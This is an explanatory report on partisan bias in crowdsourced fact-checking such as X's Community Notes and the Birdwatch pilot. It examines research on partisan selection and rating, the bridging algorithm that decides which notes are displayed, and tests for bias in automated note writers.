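# Partisan bias in crowdsourced fact-checking, and whether automated correction reproduces it

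## How crowdsourced fact-checking works and where partisanship can enter

In crowdsourced fact-checking, a social media platform's users, rather than journalists or company staff, write corrections to misleading posts and decide together which ones the public sees. Twitter launched the first large programme of this kind, Birdwatch, in January 2021, renamed it Community Notes in November 2022 and kept it running after the company became X. A note is a short correction or piece of context, with a source, that a user proposes for a post. Users who enrol to write or rate notes are called contributors.

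Other companies have followed X. Meta runs its own Community Notes programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States, and in 2026 its *Community Notes* page listed sixteen Latin American countries where tests were beginning. TikTok calls its version Footnotes, and YouTube has a similar feature. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Footnotes had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025, and that Meta's programme received about 15,000 notes from 70,000 users in its first months. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, neither Meta nor TikTok publishes its algorithm, notes or contributors' ratings. X publishes all three, which is why most of the research concerns X.

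Contributors are volunteers with political views, and they choose which posts to work on. A contributor on X can therefore focus on correcting members of the opposing party. Whether this matters depends on how a note is handled between the first complaint about a post and the time other users see a correction under it.

### The life of a note

Users with a verified phone number can request a note on a post they think needs correcting. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 5.9 million requests from 1.7 million users between July 2024 and May 2025. Once a post had five requests, X alerted its "top writers", contributors whose earlier notes had done well. Only 6.3% of requested posts reached that threshold, and the alert tended to come late. The median post took 13.4 hours to collect five requests, while the first note typically arrived after 8.2 hours. The researchers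 estimate that requests prompted notes on about 12% of the posts that reached the threshold. Otherwise, contributors chose posts themselves.

New contributors begin by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. X also provides a software interface for AI note writers, which are automated accounts that search for eligible posts and propose notes for human contributors to rate. According to X's developer guide, a note submitted through this interface can have at most 280 characters, must link to a source and must classify the post as misleading or not.

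Raters mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X's scoring program assigns it one of three statuses. A note with the status "Currently Rated Helpful" appears publicly under the post, while one with "Currently Rated Not Helpful" is rejected. A note with "Needs More Ratings" remains undecided and out of public view, and most notes never leave that status. Truong and colleagues cite a figure of 8.3% for all notes that reached helpful status up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

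A note can also lose its helpful status. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a post claiming, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A contributor proposed a note the same day, and it gained helpful status about three hours later. Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, then asked its followers to rate the note unhelpful. After about a day, the note returned to "Needs More Ratings" and disappeared from the post. Displayed notes disappear fairly often, with or without such a campaign. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, tracked 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared.

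### Four points of entry

Partisanship can enter this process through the choice of post, the wording and sources of the note, the ratings, and the rule for display.

Contributors on X choose which posts to check, which allows partisan selection: they can correct misleading posts by members of the opposing party and pass over equally misleading ones by members of their own. The people who request notes have their own preferences too. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026), an analysis of 1.1 million notes and requests, shows that requests concentrate on widely viewed posts from influential accounts, while notes are spread more evenly across languages and topics. The two groups also seem to focus on different parties. Reviewing earlier work, Chuai and colleagues report that contributors more often annotate Republican posts, whereas requesters disproportionately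 name Democratic ones.

A note can favour one side through its emphasis, its omissions and the sources it cites. Sources are the easiest of these to score. In the request study, Chuai and colleagues rated cited websites from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and found a mild left lean, with averages of roughly −0.19 to −0.21, though they could score the sources of only a fifth of all notes. This lean is weak evidence of slanted text, since a contributor may cite a left-of-centre newspaper for a plain fact. A source's politics may still affect how people receive the note. Notes with politically neutral sources drew slightly less polarised ratings, although notes with higher-quality sources, surprisingly, drew more polarised ones.

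Partisan rating means judging a note by which side wrote it or which side it helps. In the Birdwatch pilot, contributors more often rated notes unhelpful when the writer was from the other political side. The company has since hidden contributors' identities behind aliases, but a note's content can still reveal which side it helps. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs used past ratings to compare raters with note writers. They found that once a note went public, raters who usually agreed with the writer added support, while those who usually disagreed added negative ratings, which contributed substantially to the disappearance of notes.

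The rule that uses ratings to decide which notes are displayed can favour one party even if its designers favour neither. Under a simple majority vote, the larger camp wins. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which rewards notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, and Meta describes the same principle for its programme. This removes the larger camp's advantage, but it also lets either camp block a note by withholding approval. When Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes, more than 40% of the truly helpful notes stayed unpublished in every condition of that experiment. That share grew when the simulated raters concentrated on notes from their own side. On the real platform, notes on posts by left-leaning authors are more likely to disappear after display than notes on posts by right-leaning authors. The difference could come from the raters,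 the notes or the posts.

### What crowds can do when researchers choose the items

The case for crowdsourced fact-checking rests largely on experiments in which participants did not choose what to check. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,128 Americans through an online labour market. Each rated 20 articles drawn at random from 207 that Facebook's systems had selected for possible fact-checking. The participants saw only the headline and opening lines, while three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

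The professionals agreed with one another only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.62 (1 is a perfect match). A politically balanced crowd of eight people who also saw the publisher's name correlated with the professionals' average rating at 0.58, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66. This comparison favors the crowd a little, because the average of three professionals' ratings is less variable than the ratings of any one of them. Given one article that most professionals called true and one they did not, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. Crowds made up only of Democrats agreed with the professionals more than crowds made up only of Republicans, but not significantly more than mixed crowds.

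Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*. They took 135 popular articles from low-quality left-leaning, right-leaning and unaligned outlets, and collected 12,883 ratings within 72 hours of publication. Two of the researchers, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), give the results in *A Modest Ox*. Randomly drawn, politically balanced crowds matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single professional matched the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Restricting the crowd to people with high political knowledge raised its score to only 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% on that set of articles.

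Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the gap between the two studies. Their articles all came from outlets known for false stories, their respondents read whole articles instead of headlines, and the news was fresh, whereas many of the articles in the other experiment were months or years old. Fresh articles are the more realistic test for a system meant to correct posts while they are still spreading. But contributors on X have to find and cite a source, which may make them more careful than survey respondents.

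### What changes when users choose

In both experiments, the crowd rated articles it was given, and averaging cancels partisan errors only if the two parties judge the same items in comparable numbers. Allen and colleagues argued that inviting random users to rate a given article makes it hard for an organised group to flood the ratings, but that a design like Birdwatch, where people pick what to rate, "could be more vulnerable to coordinated attacks". The Kennedy note fits that description. A crowd may also be right about every post it examines and still leave most of one party's falsehoods unexamined.

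Martel, Allen and colleagues, in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, tested which headlines people choose to flag. They showed 2,380 Americans a page of 80 headlines and asked them to flag any that looked false or misleading and give a written reason. Participants most often flagged false headlines unfavourable to their own party, followed by false headlines favourable to it. They flagged true headlines far less, even those unfavourable to their party. The more politically motivated half of the sample produced about twice as many flags as the other half, and 77% of its flags were on false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the other half.

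The same researchers then examined 461 posts from the Birdwatch pilot. Of the contributors' flags on these posts, 67.1% were on false posts that favoured the other party and 11.8% were on false posts that favoured their own. Another 16.2% were on true posts that favoured the other party, and 4.8% were on true posts that favoured their own. Partisans thus chose which posts to flag along party lines, but most of the posts they flagged were false. Removing the most partisan contributors would probably reduce the bias in selection, but it would also remove many accurate corrections. These figures do not show how many misleading posts from their own side the contributors saw and did not flag.

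### Biased behaviour and unequal outcomes

That missing number matters because people often infer bias from totals. A contributor, crowd or program is biased when it treats equally misleading posts differently according to party. One party can receive more corrections than the other without such bias, and such bias can exist even when both parties receive the same number of corrections.

Suppose users of party A publish 200 misleading posts and users of party B publish 100. A checker who corrects one in ten from each side issues 20 corrections to A and 10 to B, so the outcome is unequal even though the checker is unbiased. If the checker issues 15 to each, the totals look fair, but a misleading post from B is twice as likely to be corrected as one from A.

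*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with data on 9,000 politically active Twitter users. The figures appear in an Oxford Internet Institute summary, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024). Twitter later suspended 19.6% of the accounts that had shared #Trump2020 before the 2020 election, and 4.5% of those that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. The Trump accounts had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, and this held when politically balanced groups of laypeople, instead of fact-checkers, rated the sites. A neutral policy could therefore have produced the gap in suspensions, so the gap is not evidence of a biased policy, though the data do not prove that the policy was neutral. The same caution applies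 to the finding in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) that Community Notes users flag 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones.

Examining behaviour more closely requires comparing posts that are equally misleading. The request study attempts this for 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests, using the language model GPT-4.1 to estimate how misleading each post was. When the analysis controlled for this estimate and other features of the post and its author, posts from the most right-leaning accounts had about 11% higher odds of receiving a note than posts from the most left-leaning accounts. The gap is small, and errors in the estimates could exaggerate or hide it, since GPT-4.1 agreed with trained student annotators on only 80% of a sample of 200 posts.

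### Three tests for an automated corrector

A language model that writes notes can reproduce partisan patterns from its training data or from the people whose ratings guide it.

Does it pick targets evenly? For any given level of misleadingness *m*, the probability of a correction should be the same for both parties:

P(correction | *m*, Republican author) = P(correction | *m*, Democratic author)

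Answering this question requires an independent measure of *m*, which counts of corrections by party don't provide. If another language model supplies that measure, the two models may make the same mistakes.

A program that writes fact-checking notes could choose which posts to correct fairly and still slant the text. It could write harsher notes about one party, omit context that would help that party, or cite only sources that the other side trusts. Researchers can test for this by comparing notes on similar claims from left and right, or by changing the poster's party in an otherwise identical post and seeing whether the note changes.

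An average rating doesn't show whether both sides accept a note. If 95% of left-leaning raters and 45% of right-leaning raters find a note helpful, and the two groups are the same size, the average is 70%. The ratings therefore have to be reported separately for each side. Acceptance is also different from accuracy, since a note that both sides approve can still be wrong, and one side may reject a note that is accurate.

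A program can also earn high approval ratings by avoiding contentious subjects, so those ratings mean little unless we also know which posts it addressed. Human contributors face a similar temptation. In the request study, political posts had 28.6% lower odds of receiving a note than other requested posts, and the notes they received were rated less helpful.

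## Twitter's Birdwatch pilot: partisans judging each other's posts

Birdwatch contributors classified tweets as misleading or not, explained why in a note, and rated other people's notes. These judgments show what people think is true more directly than likes or replies do. *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT's Sloan School of Management, compared them with contributors' politics. Contributors mostly challenged the other party's tweets and approved of their own side's notes. The researchers still saw promise in the programme, because professional fact-checkers agreed with most of the flags they examined.

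### Who took part, and how researchers inferred party

Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore Partisanship in Twitter Crowdsourced Fact Checking Program Birdwatch* describes how the three researchers combined Birdwatch's notes and ratings with tweets from Twitter's programming interface. The pilot was small. In a later study of it, Martel and colleagues count 4,025 users whom Twitter had accepted by the end of June 2021, five months after launch. Twitter aimed for a balance of political views among them. Only 1,046 wrote a note, and together they flagged 3,151 tweets as misleading.

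The researchers had to infer each contributor's party. Martel and colleagues describe a method that uses the accounts a person follows, so someone who follows mostly Republican politicians gets a right-leaning score. On a scale from −2.5 (Democratic) to 2.5 (Republican), the average contributor scored −0.03, though individual scores covered almost the whole scale. About 15% of contributors had no usable score.

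The accounts a user follows are an imperfect clue to their party, since some people follow politicians they oppose. Random errors of this kind misclassify some users in each party, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The actual partisan gaps in the pilot may therefore have been larger than the published ones.

### Whose tweets they challenged

Democrats were about three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, while Republicans were about 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. This is good evidence of partisan selection, because if contributors had only been responding to the supply of misleading tweets, both groups would have fact-checked the same party more often.

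It is harder to say why the Democrats' ratio was larger. Suppose a neutral contributor would challenge *r* Republican tweets for every Democratic one, and that partisans on both sides multiply that ratio by the same factor *s* in their own favour. Then:

Democrats: *r* × *s* = 3

Republicans: *s* ÷ *r* = 1.5

Solving the two equations gives *s* ≈ 2.1 and *r* ≈ 1.4. Each side would then be about twice as hard on its opponents as a neutral contributor, and Republican tweets would contain somewhat more to correct. But the same data would fit if both parties' tweets contained equal amounts to correct (*r* = 1) and Democrats were more partisan in their choices.

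A later result somewhat weakens the case that Democrats were more partisan. Martel and colleagues classified 461 of the flagged tweets by which party the content favoured, rather than by who had posted them. On that measure, Republican contributors aimed a slightly higher share of their flags at the other side than Democrats did. Contributors from both parties clearly tended to flag the other side, but which party did so more depends on how one measures it.

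### Whose notes they approved

The gaps were wider when contributors rated one another's notes. Allen, Martel and Rand found these shares of notes rated helpful:

| Raters | Notes written by Democrats | Notes written by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

Democrats' approval of notes was 40 percentage points lower when the writer was a Republican, and Republicans' approval was 61 points lower when the writer was a Democrat. A difference in quality between the parties' notes can't explain this, because both groups of raters should have preferred the better notes.

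The average of such ratings depends heavily on who the raters are. With equal numbers of raters from each party, notes by Democrats would average 54.5% approval and notes by Republicans 65.2%. If 70% of the raters were Democrats, the same notes would average 65.9% for Democrats and 56.4% for Republicans, reversing the order. A program trained to predict average helpfulness from a note's text would therefore learn both what makes a note good and how many raters came from each party, and it could not separate the two.

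The table doesn't show whether raters disliked the writer, were defending the tweet, or both. The two motives usually coincided in the pilot because partisans mostly flagged the other side's tweets. A Democrat reading a Republican's note was probably looking at criticism of a tweet that favoured Democrats. Raters also chose which notes to rate, and some may have sought out opponents' notes to reject them. Hiding writers' names, as the company later did, could reduce raters' hostility to the writer but would do little to stop them from defending the tweet.

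Allen, Martel and Rand also built statistical models to predict whether a contributor would call a tweet misleading and whether a rater would find a note helpful. They compared content features, drawn from the tweet or note, with contextual features, which describe the people involved. Contextual features predicted both judgments far better, and the users' partisanship was the strongest predictor.

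The result is strong evidence about what predicts a verdict, but it does not show that contributors ignored what they read. Whether a tweet is true often depends on facts outside it, and a statistical description of its wording will miss most of them. For example, two tweets about vote counts can use nearly the same words when one is accurate and the other false. If contributors responded to that difference, a model limited to wording would detect little of this effect.

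### Whether the flags were right

The researchers defended Birdwatch mainly by arguing that its partisans were usually correct. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the contributors on 86% of them.

At least one professional agreed on 49 of the 57 tweets (86%), but sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 75% to 93%. Requiring only one professional to agree is also a lenient standard. If two checkers each wrongly flagged 20% of accurate tweets, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would flag 36% of them.

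Martel and colleagues got a firmer figure from a larger sample of 461 tweets, each checked by two professionals. In this sample, 79.4% of contributors' notes agreed with at least one of the two, again counted as a match. The sample includes every tweet with three or more notes and 300 others drawn at random, so it over-represents tweets that drew a lot of attention. According to the paper's disclosure, Rand sat on Birdwatch's advisory board while contributing to the research. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the fear that partisans would flag whatever they disliked.

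Both samples contain only flagged tweets, so they measure precision, the share of flags that are right. Partisan selection mainly concerns recall, the share of misleading tweets that get flagged, which can differ between the parties even when precision is perfect. A contributor who flags 90 misleading Republican tweets, 10 misleading Democratic ones and nothing else has perfect precision, whether Democrats posted 10 misleading tweets or 1,000. To measure recall, the researchers would have needed professionals to check a sample of unflagged tweets.

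The headline survey by Martel and colleagues comes closer, because the researchers knew which headlines each participant had seen but not flagged. Based on their regression coefficients, the odds that someone flagged a political headline were nearly five times as high if it was false as if it was true, whichever party it favoured. The odds were about a quarter higher if the headline favoured the other party than if it favoured the participant's own, for true and false headlines alike.

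Birdwatch contributors flagged false tweets that favoured the other party nearly six times as often as false tweets that favoured their own. This ratio is not strictly comparable with the survey's, but the difference is large enough to need explaining. Birdwatch volunteers may be more partisan than paid survey respondents. They were also free to look for opponents' mistakes, whereas everyone in the survey scrolled through the same balanced page. If that freedom accounts for much of the difference, a platform could reduce partisan selection by assigning posts to contributors, but it might lose the people who come to argue with the other side.

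### Partisan motive or sincere belief

That risk is serious because few people do this work at all. About three-quarters of the users Twitter accepted never wrote a note, and 30.7% of the survey participants, who were paid, flagged nothing. In MIT Sloan's account of the pilot, Martel calls partisanship "a good incentive for people to fact-check content". Martel and colleagues later put the argument into a simple model, in which a person flags a post when the benefit exceeds the effort:

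U = β₁ × False + β₂ × Discordant − β₂ × Concordant − 1

Here U is the net benefit of flagging a post. Each label equals 1 if it applies to the post and 0 otherwise. A "discordant" post favours the other party, and a "concordant" post favours one's own. The coefficient β₁ is the strength of a person's wish to correct falsehoods, β₂ is the strength of the partisan motive, and the final 1 represents the time and effort flagging takes.

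A person with a moderate concern for accuracy (β₁ = 0.7) and no partisan motive gets U = 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 from flagging a false post, and so never flags anything. If the same person also has a partisan motive of β₂ = 0.4, flagging a false post from the other side gives 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1, so they flag it. A true post from the other side gives 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and a false post from their own side gives 0.7 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.7, so they flag neither. The partisan motive therefore leads this person to flag false posts, but only those from the other side, and an audit of the flagged posts would find every flag correct.

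The model predicts that partisan motives make flagging less accurate among people who already care a lot about accuracy. With β₁ = 1.5 and no partisan motive, a person flags every false post. A partisan motive of 0.6 is enough to stop that person from flagging false posts from their own side, and a motive above 1 makes them flag true posts from the other side.

The pilot data look more like the case of moderate concern for accuracy. Martel and colleagues split contributors into halves by how far their scores lay from the political centre. On the 461 checked tweets, the more extreme half wrote 801 flags, and 78.9% of these were on tweets the professionals considered misleading. The less extreme half wrote 397, with 79.1% on misleading tweets. Removing the more extreme half would have eliminated two-thirds of the correct flags and left accuracy almost unchanged. A further analysis suggests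 that extremity mainly affected whether people wrote any notes, and that it had no clear relationship with how many notes they wrote if they did.

However, none of these studies changed how partisan people were. The researchers measured political motivation in the survey with an index of dislike for the other party, distance from the centre on issues, and political knowledge. Including knowledge makes the index harder to interpret, since knowing more about politics should help anyone spot a false headline, whatever their motives. The main results held when the researchers tested the three measures separately, so knowledge is not the whole explanation. But people who dislike the other party may also follow the news more closely, or differ in other ways that the survey did not capture.

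A more fundamental problem is that different motives can produce the same flags. A Democrat who flags a Republican's post may want to hurt Republicans, or may sincerely think that Republican claims are more often false. If people care only about accuracy (β₂ = 0) but judge falsehood partly by whether a claim fits what they already believe, they will still flag more of the other party's posts, and most often those that are both false and discordant. Both explanations therefore predict the pattern seen in the survey and the pilot.

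Paying people for correct answers is one way to test whether partisans sincerely believe what they say or know the truth and give the party line anyway. If they know the truth, the payment should reduce their bias. Earlier experiments often found this with published statistics and with headlines that fact-checkers had already debunked. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) tested claims that people had not seen before and could not easily check. The bias persisted despite the payment, which suggests that people sincerely believed the claims that suited them.

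New posts on Twitter are often unfamiliar too, so sincere belief probably explains part of the partisan bias on Birdwatch. The evidence is indirect because Stein and colleagues studied what people believe, while Birdwatch contributors also choose which posts to evaluate. A contributor can know that an ally's post is false and leave it for others to correct, which a test of belief would not detect.

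Penalties for bad faith can deter contributors who knowingly flag accurate posts, but not those who flag them by honest mistake. If an automated corrector is trained on contributors' judgments, filtering out trolls and coordinated groups would likewise leave sincere errors in the training data, and those errors may lean towards whichever side contributed more.

Contributors may have motives other than partisan animus. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) examine the effect of having a note published in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*. Under the present system, writers who want their notes published have to satisfy people on both sides, which gives even committed partisans a reason to write fairly.

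### What happens when writers see each other's party

Birdwatch contributors wrote notes alone, and people on the other side responded only by rating them. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people write better notes together, and whether knowing each other's politics matters, in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*. Even when contributors on X use aliases, readers can guess their politics from their earlier notes.

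In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 432 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and paired them at random, some within a party and some across parties. Each person first wrote a note alone on one of 40 political posts, half from Democratic accounts and half from Republican ones. The partners then discussed the post in a chat window and revised their notes into a joint version. In half of the conditions, the chat showed names that revealed party, such as "Democrat 1" and "Republican 2", and in the other half it showed "Participant 1" and "Participant 2".

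Another 1,610 people, split evenly between the parties, rated the notes from 0 to 10, with about five Democrats and five Republicans rating each note. Three doctoral students from outside the United States served as experts and rated every note. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the average score of the two individual notes from the joint note's score.

The experts gave individual notes an average of 2.9 and joint notes 3.4, an improvement of about 17%. The difference was small, at 0.27 standard deviations. Republican raters also rated joint notes significantly higher, while the gain among Democratic raters was too small to distinguish from chance. Juncosa and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt at the same task, since everyone wrote alone first and with a partner second.

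The comparison between visible and hidden party labels does not have that weakness, because both groups followed the same order and chance decided who saw the labels:

| Raters | Average gain, party hidden | Average gain, party visible | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Democrats | 0.45 | −0.045 | 0.38 |
| Republicans | 0.54 | −0.037 | 0.44 |

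When labels were visible, the benefit of working together shrank to almost nothing in the experts' ratings and disappeared in Democrats' and Republicans' ratings. The agreement among these three groups is the most persuasive part of the result, because Democrats and Republicans disagreed sharply about notes on Birdwatch, yet here both saw less improvement in the notes from labelled pairs.

The labels reduced the gain even in pairs from the same party, so hostility between the parties cannot be the full explanation. Pairs who saw labels lengthened their notes less, but the labels' effect remained after the researchers accounted for length and the number of links. These pairs' chats contained somewhat more talk of party identity, more disagreement and more concessions on average, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment does not establish how the labels did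 harm.

Political diversity had a less consistent effect. On posts from Republican accounts, mixed pairs improved their notes by 0.78 points in the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans. This difference, based on about 70 pairs, was barely statistically significant. Pairs of Democrats did no better on those posts than pairs of Republicans, and on posts from Democratic accounts the pair's political makeup made no clear difference. The researchers tested several such combinations, so this one positive result needs to be replicated before a platform relies on it.

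Juncosa and colleagues suggest that platforms pair contributors who have different views without telling them each other's party. The results support hiding party labels more strongly than they support pairing people with different views. Both measures would need a trial with volunteers, because the participants were paid, worked on posts they had not chosen, and saw party labels far more explicit than the clues on a real platform. The experiment also varied what writers knew about each other, not what raters knew about writers, so its results don't show how much of the 40-point and 61-point gaps on Birdwatch would have disappeared if the notes had been anonymous.

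## The 2022 change from majority vote to agreement across viewpoints

Until 28 February 2022, a Birdwatch note gained helpful status when at least 84% of its raters called it helpful. Supporters of one party could reach this high threshold on their own if few of their opponents rated the note. Twitter then replaced the rule with a bridging algorithm, which X still uses in an extended form.

Wojcik, Hilgard and six colleagues, all then at Twitter, describe the algorithm's design and tests in *Birdwatch* (2022). Raters in the pilot had approved far more of their own side's notes than of the other side's, so a high approval rate could mean either that a note was good or that most of its raters shared its politics. The algorithm is meant to distinguish between these two explanations.

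### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm predicts the rating that each person will give each note:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. X now counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5.

The global mean reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful. The rater intercept measures one person's leniency and is positive for someone who approves most notes and negative for a harsh rater. The rater factor places that person on the main line of disagreement, and the note factor shows which end of the line the note appeals to. The model multiplies these two factors, so the predicted rating rises when their signs match and falls when they differ. The note intercept, which is the helpfulness score, measures the note's appeal after the other terms have accounted for leniency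 and viewpoint. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to gain helpful status.

The program has no information about anyone's party. It adjusts all these numbers together until its predictions come as close as possible to the actual ratings. People who have approved the same notes end up with similar factors.

Suppose the global mean is 0.2, every rater intercept is 0, left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. Note A has 100 raters. All 90 on the left call it helpful, and none of the 10 on the right do. Its approval rate is 90%, so it passes the old rule. Under the new rule, its intercept *i* and factor *f* have to reproduce both sides' ratings:

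Left-leaning raters: 0.2 + *i* − *f* = 1

Right-leaning raters: 0.2 + *i* + *f* = 0

The solution is *i* = 0.3 and *f* = −0.5. Note A scores 0.3 and fails.

Note B has the approval of 80% of the raters on each side, so its overall approval is also 80% and it fails the old rule. Both sides give it the same average rating of 0.8, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which passes the new rule.

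In this simplified case, the helpfulness score is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.2. The number of raters on each side does not affect the score, so the larger side loses its advantage. For example, another 900 approving raters on the left would raise Note A's overall approval to 99%, but its score would stay at 0.3.

The same arithmetic shows that the rule doesn't strictly require both sides to approve, because very strong support from one side can make up for fairly weak support from the other. A note approved by everyone on the left and 25% of the right would score 0.625 − 0.2 = 0.425 and pass. X has since also required the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but this note's factor of −0.375 meets that condition too.

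### Why one-sided support counts for little

The example assumes plenty of ratings from both sides. Real notes often have few. In Birdwatch's first 45 weeks, the median note received four ratings and the median rater gave eight. Wojcik and colleagues therefore left out notes with fewer than five ratings and people who had given fewer than ten. They also added a penalty that discourages the program from explaining sparse ratings with large numbers. The program minimises this total:

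squared prediction errors + 0.15 × squared intercepts + 0.03 × squared factors

The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors. To see the effect, suppose a note has only five ratings, all "helpful" and all from left-leaning raters, and the other numbers are as before. The note may be excellent, or the raters may have liked its politics. The ratings fit both explanations equally well, because any intercept *i* and factor *f* with *i* − *f* = 0.8 reproduce them exactly.

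The model penalizes a large intercept more than a large factor, so the solution with the lowest penalty attributes about five-sixths of the approval to shared viewpoint. The factor is about −0.66 and the helpfulness score is about 0.13, far below the threshold for display. If both penalties were 0.15, the score would be about 0.39, almost enough for display. With the heavier penalty on intercepts, approval from one side counts mainly as a sign of the raters' politics until people on the other side approve too.

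Wojcik and colleagues chose this caution because they considered it worse to display a poor note than to leave a good one hidden. Notes that score −0.08 or below get the status "not helpful", and those between −0.08 and 0.40 stay undecided.

The program also filters the raters. In the 2022 version, it calculated provisional scores, then dropped anyone whose early ratings had matched the provisional outcomes less than 66% of the time. It also dropped raters who had written too many poor notes, then recalculated the scores. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

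The filters keep out careless and malicious raters, but they can also exclude people who sincerely disagree with the outcomes. If such disagreement is more common on one side, that side will lose more of its raters, and those who remain will be the ones who agree most often with the other side. "Agreement across viewpoints" would then mean agreement among the more conciliatory people on each side.

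### Whether the new rule chose better notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested how notes affected agreement with a tweet's claim by surveying Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. They randomly assigned respondents to see a misleading tweet either alone or with a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes that passed the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the claim than people who saw no note. For notes that the bridging algorithm selected, the reduction was 41%.

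A separate group of respondents judged whether the notes were helpful. Notes chosen by the bridging algorithm scored about three percentage points higher than the baseline selections among Democrats and about ten points higher among Republicans. The larger gain suggests that the older method had selected notes that Republicans in particular disliked.

The 41% figure is probably too high. Twitter used the December survey to choose among several candidate algorithms, and the highest score in such a comparison is usually due partly to luck. When the researchers tested the chosen algorithm on 46 newer notes in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. The April survey had different notes as well as different respondents, so luck may not explain the whole difference, but 26% is the safer estimate of the effect of the notes the algorithm selects.

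The notes reduced agreement with misleading tweets by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, but nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Many of the other Republicans were neutral, and at least 70% of each party rated the notes either helpful or neutral. Still, this gap of roughly 30 points among ordinary users remained after the algorithm had chosen notes for their broad appeal, so Republicans in general may not be satisfied by a note that satisfies those who volunteer as raters.

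Twitter also ran an experiment on the platform. Users randomly assigned to see notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated tweets. This is good evidence that notes affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that the bridging algorithm does better than a majority vote, because the comparison group saw no notes.

None of these tests directly measured the notes' accuracy, and Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the notes "are not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy". The algorithm selects for agreement, which tends to indicate accuracy only if raters on each side catch errors that the other side misses.

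### Whether contributors became less partisan

The new rule might also change how people behave, because a party's supporters have less reason to approve a weak note from their own side once they can no longer get it displayed on their own. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, looked for such a change by comparing the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Their analysis covers 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors across the two periods, though people active in both may be counted twice.

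The researchers drew a network for each period, linking a rater to a note writer when the rater's verdicts on that writer's notes were clearly positive or clearly negative. They then divided the contributors into two camps so that as many positive links as possible fell within a camp and as many negative links as possible ran between camps. Some links never fit such a division, for example when someone regularly approves an opponent's notes. The measure of alignment compares the number of misfits with the number expected if the positive and negative signs were shuffled at random:

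alignment = 1 − (observed misfits ÷ misfits after shuffling)

An alignment of 1 means two perfectly opposed camps, and 0 means no more division than chance would produce. After the change, contributors became more critical of one another, with the share of negative links rising from 0.320 to 0.390. But their criticism followed camp lines less closely, with alignment falling from 0.740 to 0.649.

That combination is consistent with raters having begun to judge notes on their merits, since a fair rater rejects bad notes from both sides. Bertani and colleagues suggest another reason for the rise in negative ratings. New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match a note's eventual status. Finding one obvious flaw takes less work than checking that every source supports the text, so "not helpful" may be the easier rating to give.

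The positions the algorithm infers for raters and notes also became less divided into two clusters. The decline was gradual, which is equally consistent with a slow adjustment to the new rule and with any other slow change on the platform.

### The limits of comparing before with after

Twitter changed the rule for everyone at once, so no group of contributors kept the old rule for comparison. Other changes in early 2022 could have produced the same figures. The number of people rating notes more than doubled between the two periods, from 6,155 to 12,813, and Twitter announced the new rule as part of an expansion of the programme.

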